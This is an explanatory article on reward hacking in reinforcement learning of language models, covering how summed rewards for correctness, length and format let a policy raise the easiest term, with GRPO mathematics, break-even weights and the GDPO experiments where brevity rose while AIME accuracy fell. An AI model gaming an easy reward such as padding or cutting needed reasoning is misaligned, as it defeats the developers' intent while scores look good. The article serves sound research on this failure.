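# Reward hacking through easy objectives such as response length when several rewards are combined

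## How several reward signals become one number

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to encourage. Developers often train a language model on several scores at once, such as correctness, safety, format and length, and add them into a single number. The model can then reward hack by raising whichever score is easiest to raise, often just by writing longer or shorter answers, while the harder scores improve little or even fall.

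The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

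### Learning a reward from preferences

No program can check whether a letter of condolence or an explanation of a tenancy agreement is good. For such requests, developers derive the reward from human judgements, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Finally, the team used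 reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the fine-tuned GPT-3, to obtain high scores from the reward model on prompts that needed no human labels.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, it gives the probability that a person prefers a as

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

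where r(x, a) is the score of response a. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%. A lead of one point means about 73%, a lead of two points about 88%. For every pair in which the labeller chose a, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), which pushes the score of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

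Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The preference labels are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A preference pair also records which response a person chose but not why. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, a score that rises with length may fit the data quite well, even if people chose them for other reasons.

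Pushing the policy towards the highest possible score is therefore risky. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores for unusual text may mean little. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who gave their names to the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions). The policy no longer maximises the average score alone but the average of

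r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here y is the response, π(y | x) is its probability under the policy, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for a drift towards padding as for an equally large drift towards better content. It is also very small for a somewhat longer answer that the reference model already gave a fair probability.

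### The weighted sum

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without a reward model because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with such rules. For a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers added together an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning between designated markers. For the final stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself, they added together a reasoning reward, a general reward that came partly from reward models for helpfulness and safety, and a language reward equal to the share of words in the target language.

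The general form is a weighted sum,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

in which each r is one reward signal and each w the weight the developer gives it. The result is the aggregated reward. A weight acts on whatever scale its reward happens to have. In one experiment by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so that with equal weights correctness could move the total by six points and format by only one.

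The sum also discards information. Suppose correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1 and weighted equally. A correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short enough both get a total of 1, so the training algorithm receives the same reward for each.

### From rewards to updates

A reward by itself does not tell the algorithm whether to make a response more or less likely. For that it needs a baseline, and the distance from the baseline is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response, a negative one lowers it, and a larger value means a stronger push. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, obtains its baseline from an extra network that predicts the reward, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common choice for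 training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If a model generates four rollouts for one mathematics problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces the whole text of the correct answer, including any detours or repetition.

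These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides by G instead, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58 for the same example. This difference in scale is why a pair of rollouts with rewards 0 and 1 has advantages of ±0.71 in some papers and ±1 in others. Under either convention, if all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With several rewards, it is common to put the aggregated reward into the same formula, which adds complications.

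GRPO keeps the KL penalty but adds it to the loss instead of the reward. The penalty's strength, β, varies widely. It was 0.04 for *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for *DeepSeek-R1*, and some teams leave the penalty out.

### Reward hacking and easy objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes reward hacking as finding solutions that are valid in a literal sense but do not meet the designer's intent. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the agent exploits a bug or gap in its training environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Hacking through length mostly comes from flawed rewards, since a padded answer exploits no bug, and the remedy is to change what is rewarded.

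Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about, from the proxy reward, which the algorithm optimises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. So practically every useful proxy is hackable in principle, though a given training run may not get far enough for hacking to occur.

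*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical criterion for judging an actual run, which is that hacking has occurred when the optimised policy gets less true reward than a base policy. For a language model, the obvious base policy is the model before this stage of training. The criterion is lenient in one respect, because a policy can pass by improving slightly overall while making no progress on its hardest objective.

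*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists combining several rewards as a possible defence against reward hacking, but it has in mind several measures of the same goal, because it would be harder for a policy to fool all of them at once. Rewards for correctness and brevity measure different goals, so a policy can raise their sum by actually improving on one and ignoring the other.

Which reward a model optimises depends largely on how easy each one is to raise. An easy objective is a reward signal that the current policy can raise quickly with a simple change in behaviour, regardless of the signal's importance or starting score. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to call external software tools, fewer than 5% of its outputs had the required format at the start. After 100 training steps with GRPO, 76% did, while average accuracy had risen only from 18% to 30%.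 A stronger model that already got the format right would have had nothing left to gain from the format reward.

Length is easy for almost every language model. A program can count the tokens of any response without error. The policy needs no new skill either, since it already produces short and long answers and only has to change how often it produces each, by dropping a check of its own working or by adding a summary nobody asked for. And rollouts for the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so that a reward which varies with length ranks them in every group. (A pass-or-fail limit is less informative: if all rollouts fall on the same side of it, there is nothing to compare.)

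On hard problems, the correctness reward often provides no learning signal because every answer in a group is wrong. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts. *Learning on the Job* (2025) derives that, for right-or-wrong rewards under GRPO, the learning signal is greatest when the policy succeeds half the time. In a mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens reached its maximum in roughly the first 100 of 500 steps.

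### Two ways for length to enter the reward

In chat training, the reward model may favor longer answers even though the developer has written no length term and sees only one score, perhaps labeled helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this preference to the people who rate the answers. Complex answers are hard to assess and length looks like thoroughness, so raters tend to give longer answers better ratings, and the reward model learns the association. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes long explanations among its practical examples of reward hacking.

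Length bias is a change in score caused by length when the quality of the content stays fixed. It can favour long or short answers, and verbosity bias is the kind that favours long ones. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for an extra paragraph that contributes nothing. Of two equally good answers, it will predict that people choose the longer one 62% of the time, and training will reward the empty paragraph as much as a real improvement of 0.5 points. A single learned score can therefore act like a weighted sum whose weights nobody chose. To limit this bias, *DeepSeek-R1* kept preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across its 66,000 preference pairs. It also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, having found that longer use may lead to reward hacking.

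In reasoning training, by contrast, developers add an explicit reward for shorter output, because reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, which takes time and computing power. *DLER* (2025) gives the usual form as R′ = R + L, a correctness reward plus a length term. *SmartThinker* (2026) also finds that most GRPO-based methods for efficient reasoning combine accuracy and length in a fixed formula, with a coefficient on the length part. The length reward is deliberate and visible in the code, but the policy may cut workings that it needs. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) calls it reward hacking when a model trades accuracy for shorter reasoning, and adjusts its length penalty to prevent this.

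Answers can become longer or shorter without becoming worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no reward for length, yet its responses grew steadily during training while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers doubled the maximum response length late in the run, length and accuracy both jumped. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and brevity. The share of its answers above 4,000 tokens on the MATH benchmark fell from 26% to 0.5%, with no loss of accuracy on that benchmark.

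A change in length is a fault when it worsens something the designer valued more, so recognising the fault requires knowing what the designer valued. The language reward in *DeepSeek-R1* slightly lowered the model's performance. The developers measured the loss and accepted it in exchange for readable reasoning, which makes it a trade-off rather than a hack. The same loss would count as a failure if they had wanted accuracy above all, or if nobody had measured it.

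## Why a weighted sum favours its easiest part

Suppose a developer adds a reward for short answers to a reward for correct ones, and after a few hundred steps the answers are short but accuracy has not changed. The weighted sum may give short, careless answers a higher total than long, careful ones, in which case training is maximising the sum as specified. Or a careful policy may earn the higher total, but training has not reached it. More training can help only in the second case, and it makes matters worse in the first.

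### The break-even weight

Take a hard mathematics problem that the policy solves 30% of the time with a long answer and 10% of the time with a short one. A correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns w. The expected totals are

long answer: 0.30

short answer: 0.10 + w

Short answers earn a higher total reward once w, the weight on brevity, exceeds 0.20. This threshold is the accuracy lost by answering briefly, multiplied by the weight on correctness if that weight is not 1.

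If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a short answer earns 0.25, the policy can still score higher on average by keeping its answers short. It can get the brevity reward every time, whereas a long answer raises its chance of the correctness reward by only 20 percentage points, which adds 0.20 on average. Developers who set weights by importance alone easily overlook how much easier one reward is to get than the other.

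The break-even weight also differs from prompt to prompt, as these invented but plausible figures show:

| Problem | Long answer correct | Short answer correct | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 96% | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 80% | 45% | 0.35 |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Almost out of reach | 2% | 1% | 0.01 |

At w = 0.10, the best policy gives short answers to the routine problem and the nearly impossible one, and long answers to the other two. The developer probably wanted short answers to the routine problem. Short answers to the nearly impossible problem are more worrying, because long attempts might have become much more successful with further training, and a policy that stops making them can't learn from them.

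All this assumes that the policy can tell routine prompts from hard ones. If half the prompts are of each kind and the policy uses the same answer length for all of them, its choice of length depends on the average loss of accuracy from short answers, which is 0.11. At w = 0.15, such a policy gives short answers to every prompt, although long answers on the hard half would produce a higher weighted sum.

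The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a reward model with verbosity bias, except that the developer has to estimate the hidden bonus for length.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Trying many values of w may not produce a good compromise. Suppose there is also a medium-length answer, which earns half the brevity reward and is correct 18% of the time. It lies on the Pareto front of the three options, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. It scores higher than the long answer only if 0.18 + 0.5w > 0.30, so w must be above 0.24. It scores higher than the short answer only if 0.18 + 0.5w > 0.10 + w, so w must be below 0.16. No value of w meets both conditions, so the medium answer never has the highest score.

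On a plot of accuracy against brevity, the medium answer lies below the straight line between the long and the short one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights. The medium answer is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull. If it were correct 24% of the time, it would lie above the line, and the weighted sum would select it for any w between 0.12 and 0.28.

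*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises this limit as an objection to training language models with fixed weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the objection holds for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. But a language model samples its responses, so it can give the long answer half the time and the short answer half the time. On average it then earns half the brevity reward and is correct 20% of the time, which beats the medium answer's 18%.

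Qiu and colleagues prove that the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a shape without dents, when a problem has finitely many states and actions and every stochastic policy is allowed. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. A real network trained for a limited time may not reach every mixture, so dents can persist in practice. The averages can also mislead, because a policy that alternates between essays and one-liners can have a medium average length when the developer wanted every answer to be of medium length.

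Even without dents, weights give poor control. If q is the probability of a short answer on the hard problem, the expected total is

0.30 + q(w − 0.20)

The best q is 0 when w is below 0.20 and 1 when w is above it, and at exactly 0.20 every q scores the same. A small change in weight across that threshold therefore moves the best q from one extreme to the other. Qiu and colleagues show the same effect with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights every mixture of the two scores 0.5, and with any other weights one action alone scores highest. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best value each objective could reach on its own, so that different weights select different mixtures.

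The convex hull limit applies to objectives that the developer included in the sum. It doesn't depend on how hard they are to learn, so it would affect even a perfect optimiser.

### Why the easy reward rises first

Training can also fail when the weights are right, meaning that a policy with the desired behaviour would earn a higher total reward than the trained policy. A developer can check for this by using the same aggregated reward to score a sample of responses that show the desired behaviour. If they score higher on average than the trained policy's own responses to the same prompts, the problem is that training did not find the higher-scoring behaviour.

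A small calculation gives most of the answer. Consider a reward that pays w for success and nothing for failure, and let p be the policy's probability of success. Suppose that a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, controls this probability through p = σ(θ), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The expected reward is wp. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient, the push that training exerts on θ, is

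d(wp)/dθ = w p(1 − p)

The push on a reward is largest when half the policy's answers earn it (p = 0.5) and falls to zero when none or all of them do. If half the answers are already short enough, the push on length is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at w = 1. If 5% are correct, the push on correctness is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. At equal weights, length gets about five times the push that correctness does.

The gap in visible progress is even wider, because a given change in θ also moves p by less when p is near 0 or 1. If θ follows the gradient in very small steps, the success rate grows at the speed

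dp/dt = w p²(1 − p)²

With the same starting values, the share of short answers at first grows about 28 times as fast as the share of correct ones. Solving the equation for both shows that when the share of short answers has risen from 50% to 80%, the share of correct answers has risen from 5% to only 7%. When 90% of answers are short, about 12% are correct.

After that, correctness catches up. The push on correctness grows as it approaches 50%, while the push on length fades as length approaches saturation. Correctness reaches 50% at about the time length reaches 95%. In this simple model, then, the delay in learning correctness is temporary, and a run that stops early looks like a failure only because it hasn't trained for long enough. A developer could also remove the initial imbalance by giving correctness 5.3 times the weight of length.

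### Groups without a correct answer

Real training estimates the gradient from rollouts. At a success rate of 5%, 44% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). Raising the weight on correctness has no effect in those groups, because every rollout's correctness reward is zero. When each rollout has an even chance of meeting the length limit (p = 0.5), all 16 fall on the same side of it only about three times in 100,000.

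*VeriGate* (2026) notes that when correctness is the only reward and no answer in a group is correct, only the KL penalty still acts on the policy, which can cause the policy to drift or even unlearn. When the developer adds a length reward, the same group produces a full update based entirely on length.

Lowering the weight w on length does not help when length is the only reward that varies within a group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so w scales both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. In a group of eight short and eight long wrong answers, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1 whether w is 1 or 0.01 (if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by the group size G). This fits a remark by Liu and colleagues that a model often concentrates on a much easier objective whatever weight the developer gives it. *MO-GRPO*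 (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that GRPO's advantage tends to follow the reward that varies most.

Uninformative groups are common. In a run with a right-or-wrong reward on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of groups with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a mathematics run in which 70% of steps had no gradient. Both figures include groups in which every rollout was correct, because the model comes to solve easy problems every time while still failing hard ones every time. If the sum included a length reward, these all-correct groups would also produce updates based only on length. Such updates are mostly harmless on the easy problems, because they favour the shortest of several correct answers, but the same network answers the hard problems, and the preference for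 short answers may carry over to them.

*What Broke & Why* recommends partial credit, so that a nearly correct attempt scores higher than a hopeless one and the model is rewarded for gradual improvement. Sparse rewards also cause difficulty outside language models. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies with several objectives, finds that an objective with sparse rewards is hard to optimise alongside others, and that the policy may never reach that objective's best values.

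### What the calculation leaves out

The one-logit model assumes a 5% success rate on every problem. In practice, a policy could have the same average by solving a tenth of the problems half the time and the rest never. Then 90% of groups would have no correct rollout instead of 44%, and the policy would learn very efficiently from the remaining tenth. Average accuracy on a dataset therefore gives little idea of how much correctness signal there is, and a developer has to look at success rates per prompt.

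The model also leaves out GRPO's rescaling. For one right-or-wrong reward, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives a gradient that scales with the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). This narrows the contrast in the example to 0.5 against 0.22, but only if GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation. If the developer adds the rewards first, GRPO divides both pushes by the same standard deviation, and the ratio stays at about five.

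A more serious omission is that length and correctness each have their own logit here, so that progress on one never disturbs the other. A language model uses the same parameters for both. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what sharing does in a very small case. Their policy faces two situations with two actions each, and a different action is correct in each situation. One parameter is common to both situations and pushes the policy towards the same action in each, so whatever helps in one situation hurts in the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the two success rates, the exact learning speed of the first is

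dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The subtracted term is the interference. At the starting values used above, J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.5, the speed is negative, so the weaker success rate falls from 5% to about 2%. It starts to recover only after the stronger one has passed 95%. By then the weaker one's gradient is tiny, so a long plateau follows. A developer watching only the total would see fast early progress and then a flat line.

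Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all. They find that if starting points are spread evenly over all directions, more than half of the low-performing ones lie in such a region. The plateaus disappear if the two situations share no parameters, or if the policy learns from correct examples instead of its own attempts. The gradient for a correct example is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest when the policy is worst. With eight components instead of two, the system passes through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

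The components in these equations are separate situations, whereas length and correctness are two rewards for the same response, so the equations do not predict an actual training run. They do show that the neglected objective can get worse for a while even when the two objectives are perfectly compatible, as they are in this small case, where the best policy succeeds in both situations every time.

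The calculation also leaves out that correctness depends on a long chain of steps, not on one number, and that longer workings often help to get those steps right. When they do, the push towards brevity directly lowers p for correctness, which brings back the break-even problem.

### Low reward variance and slow learning

The expression p(1 − p) is also the variance of a right-or-wrong reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to rewards of any kind. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores across the current policy's responses to one prompt. This variance is low if the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

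Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. The time grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The theorem covers general language-model policies, but it assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps, and it leaves unspecified constants that depend on the network, the KL penalty and the maximum response length. The lower bound is also fairly weak, since it rises by a factor of only 1.7 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, much less than the one-logit model suggests.

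A second theorem, proved only for policies that store a separate number for every possible response, shows that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from an almost entirely inaccurate one. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with several reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgement to measure the true reward. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair correctly, but its scores differed little, with a variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the data, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy alone did not predict either gain. Inaccurate reward models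 lose their advantage with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

These results concern objectives that are in the reward but barely distinguish the policy's current responses. They explain why a hard correctness reward is slow to optimise by itself, but they do not prove that it is neglected in a sum, because the theorem uses the variance of the whole training reward. If length and correctness vary independently with the values used above, the total variance at equal weights is 0.25 + 0.0475, about 0.30, and 84% of it comes from length. The total is high enough to hide how little correctness contributes, so the variance of each reward has to be measured separately.

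Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. An objective that is easy for a strong model may give a weak one almost nothing to learn from, so reward weights that worked for one model may fail for another.

### Objectives missing from the sum

If the developer leaves a quality out of the reward altogether, no amount of training gives the policy a reason to improve it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content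 and the well-being of the community, but reward only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

One theorem shows that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its lowest possible value. Another gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whatever the optimisation method. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Another is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains.

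When a language model is rewarded for correctness and brevity, an obvious missing attribute is whether a reader can follow the working. Explanation takes tokens, which lowers the brevity reward, so the first theorem suggests that training will cut explanation to the minimum that correctness requires. "Arbitrarily badly off" is too strong here, since an answer cannot have less than no explanation. The theory does not cover correctness itself, which is in the sum with a positive weight. But groups without a correct rollout come close to the situation it describes, because correctness is effectively missing from the sum for that update.

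The idea that effort moves to whatever earns a reward is older than language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several duties, some easier to measure than others. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, and would drill the basic skills on the test instead.

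In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how burdensome a worker finds the job depends on effort across all tasks. If the tasks draw on the same attention, a bonus for the measured one takes effort away from the other, and the best bonus is smaller than the value of the measured work. Suppose that both tasks are equally valuable, measurement is exact, and each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the unmeasured one. The best bonus is then half the value of the measured work. In an extreme case, where the unmeasured task is essential and the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, they prove that a fixed wage is best. The nearest equivalent in training is to drop the brevity reward if it might harm something the developer cannot score.

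Their theory covers both tasks that nobody can measure, which are left out, and tasks that are included but measured noisily. It fits chat training quite well, where length is exact and helpfulness is a rough estimate. It fits mathematics less well, because correctness is hard to achieve there but a program can measure it as reliably as length. Part of the argument also doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on workers disliking risk, and a policy has no such aversion.

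*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this framework to AI training. It assumes that a model divides a limited effort among several qualities. For each quality, the model's behaviour reflects a mixture of the reward's weight and the designer's true weight. The distortion index is the ratio of this mixture to the true weight, and it measures how strongly training distorts that quality. Qualities that the reward omits have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that they get too little effort. If the reward gives length more weight than the designer does, the index for length is above one, and the paper offers this as an explanation of padding.

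They extend the result to qualities that the reward includes but underweights. Their proof shows that the quality with the lowest index gets too little effort, and this can be an included quality when nothing is missing from the reward. They also conclude that any quality with an index below one gets too little, which goes too far because effort is limited and only relative weights matter. Suppose correctness and clarity deserve equal weight, the reward gives correctness 0.8 instead of 1 and omits clarity, and behaviour reflects the reward and the true weights equally. The effective weights are then 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for clarity. If quality grows with the square root of effort, correctness gets 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, even though its index is 0.9.

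The extension to included qualities also assumes that the same effort improves each of them equally. Wang and Huang observe that formatting takes little effort to improve and factual accuracy takes a lot, and that such differences can change the ranking. For length and correctness, this difference in effort is the central problem, so the distortion index can reveal a badly chosen weight but gives little information about an objective that is hard to improve.

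## What happens when an easy reward is added to a hard one

In the experiments for *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues combined a reward for correct answers with one for short responses and tracked both throughout training. They used GRPO to train three small models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. The models were Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A correct final answer earned one point. A response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another point, even if the answer was wrong.

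With the smallest model, the correctness reward fell during about the first 100 steps, while the length reward rose to its maximum. Correctness then recovered, as the one-logit model predicts once the easy reward has saturated. But after about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again, and the longest response in each batch became much longer.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, generating 16 answers per problem and allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy before and after training with GRPO and, for the seven-billion-parameter model, the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens.

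| Benchmark | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, 7B | Over-length answers, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29.8% → 23.1% | 63.7% → 54.6% | 55.4% → 50.2% | 85.6% → 2.1% |
| MATH | 84.3% → 83.6% | 94.6% → 93.9% | 93.6% → 94.1% | 26.0% → 0.5% |
| AMC | 62.0% → 64.5% | 84.5% → 85.2% | 82.9% → 83.8% | 57.2% → 0.6% |
| Minerva | 38.4% → 43.5% | 50.7% → 52.4% | 49.8% → 53.2% | 41.8% → 0.2% |
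| Olympiad | 44.1% → 44.3% | 65.7% → 66.8% | 58.2% → 60.2% | 60.6% → 1.1% |

All three models became less accurate on AIME, the benchmark on which they had most often exceeded the limit, but improved on AMC, Minerva and Olympiad. The seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss on AIME.

AIME has only 30 problems a year, and a loss of 5.2 points amounts to 25 of 480 answers. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs in their tool-calling experiment but mention no repeated runs for mathematics. Scores fell for all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

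The gains on the other benchmarks have at least two possible causes. Five hundred steps of training on mathematics problems may have improved the models in general, and shorter answers may have helped directly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy first rises and then falls as answers get longer. With longer answers, the model's most common result is more often correct, but individual results also vary more. A model whose answers are initially longer than the best length can therefore become more accurate when they are shortened.

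### Why accuracy on AIME fell

After training, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME fell by 5.2 points, while the share of its answers within the length limit rose by 83.5 points, from 14.4% to 97.9%. This trade increases the summed reward if the weight on length is above 0.052 / 0.835, or about 0.06. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 1, so the sum was much higher for the trained model than for the original.

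Some of the loss was avoidable. With the same rewards and weights, the paper's own algorithm, GDPO, which rescales each reward separately, reached 53.1% on AIME with only 0.2% of answers over the limit. This is better on both objectives, so there was a policy with a higher total reward that GRPO did not find. GDPO brought the smallest model to 29.4%, almost its original accuracy. Qwen3-4B reached 56.9%, 6.8 points below its starting level, so for that model a better optimiser recovered only a quarter of the loss.

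*DLER*, from largely the same team at NVIDIA, provides further evidence that answers can be short without being less accurate. It starts from the same seven-billion-parameter model and also sets a limit of 4,000 tokens. The trained model scored 55.6% on AIME with an average of 3,230 tokens, compared with 55.4% and 13,241 tokens before training. The paper attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the length penalty.

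But the two experiments used different rewards. In *DLER*, a response got no reward if it was wrong or over the length limit, so an answer was never rewarded just for being short. With plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME still fell steadily as the answers became shorter. A tight limit can therefore lower accuracy under GRPO even without a separate bonus for short answers.

The limit on response length during training may also have contributed to the loss in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They allowed 8,000 tokens per response, far fewer than the original model's average on AIME. The limit must have cut off many long attempts before they reached a result, so these attempts earned nothing for correctness. The correctness reward alone would then have pushed the model towards shorter answers. Liu and colleagues do not report a run with the same limit and no length reward, which would be needed to show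 how much the length reward added to the loss.

### Lowering the weight on length

The obvious remedy is to pay less for short answers. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the seven-billion-parameter model with four different weights on length. These are the results under GRPO:

| Weight on length | AIME accuracy | AIME over-length answers | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
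|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% |

With the length reward weighted at 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-length answers on AIME hardly changed. It rose clearly only at 0.25, and even then stayed far below the original 85.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights do not reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than the other.

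That conclusion is fair for length, but AIME accuracy rose with every cut in the weight. At a weight of 0.25, the model had recovered 3.1 of the 5.2 points it lost at equal weights. Each cut added only about one point, or five answers out of 480, and no other benchmark shows a similar trend. The lower weights may have helped on problems that needed long answers, but the evidence is weak.

The structure of the reward explains part of the weak response. With any weight w between 0 and 1, the four possible outcomes have the same order:

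correct and short (1 + w) > correct and long (1) > wrong and short (w) > wrong and long (0)

At w = 1, a long correct answer and a short wrong one earn the same total reward. The first cut to w breaks this tie in favour of correctness, and later cuts change only the gaps between the outcomes' rewards. In groups without a correct answer, w has no effect because GRPO's normalisation cancels it. All four weights are well above the break-even value of 0.06, so the original long answers never earned more total reward than the short ones.

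In other set-ups, length can change more smoothly with the strength of the penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested a different length penalty at several strengths. As the penalty became weaker, answers grew steadily longer, while performance first improved and then levelled off. At a strength of 1.0, answers became much shorter but the model performed little better than it had at the start, and the paper settled on 0.33. A sweep of penalty strengths may therefore work, but the developer has to measure both accuracy and length at every setting.

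### Readable text that is not a translation

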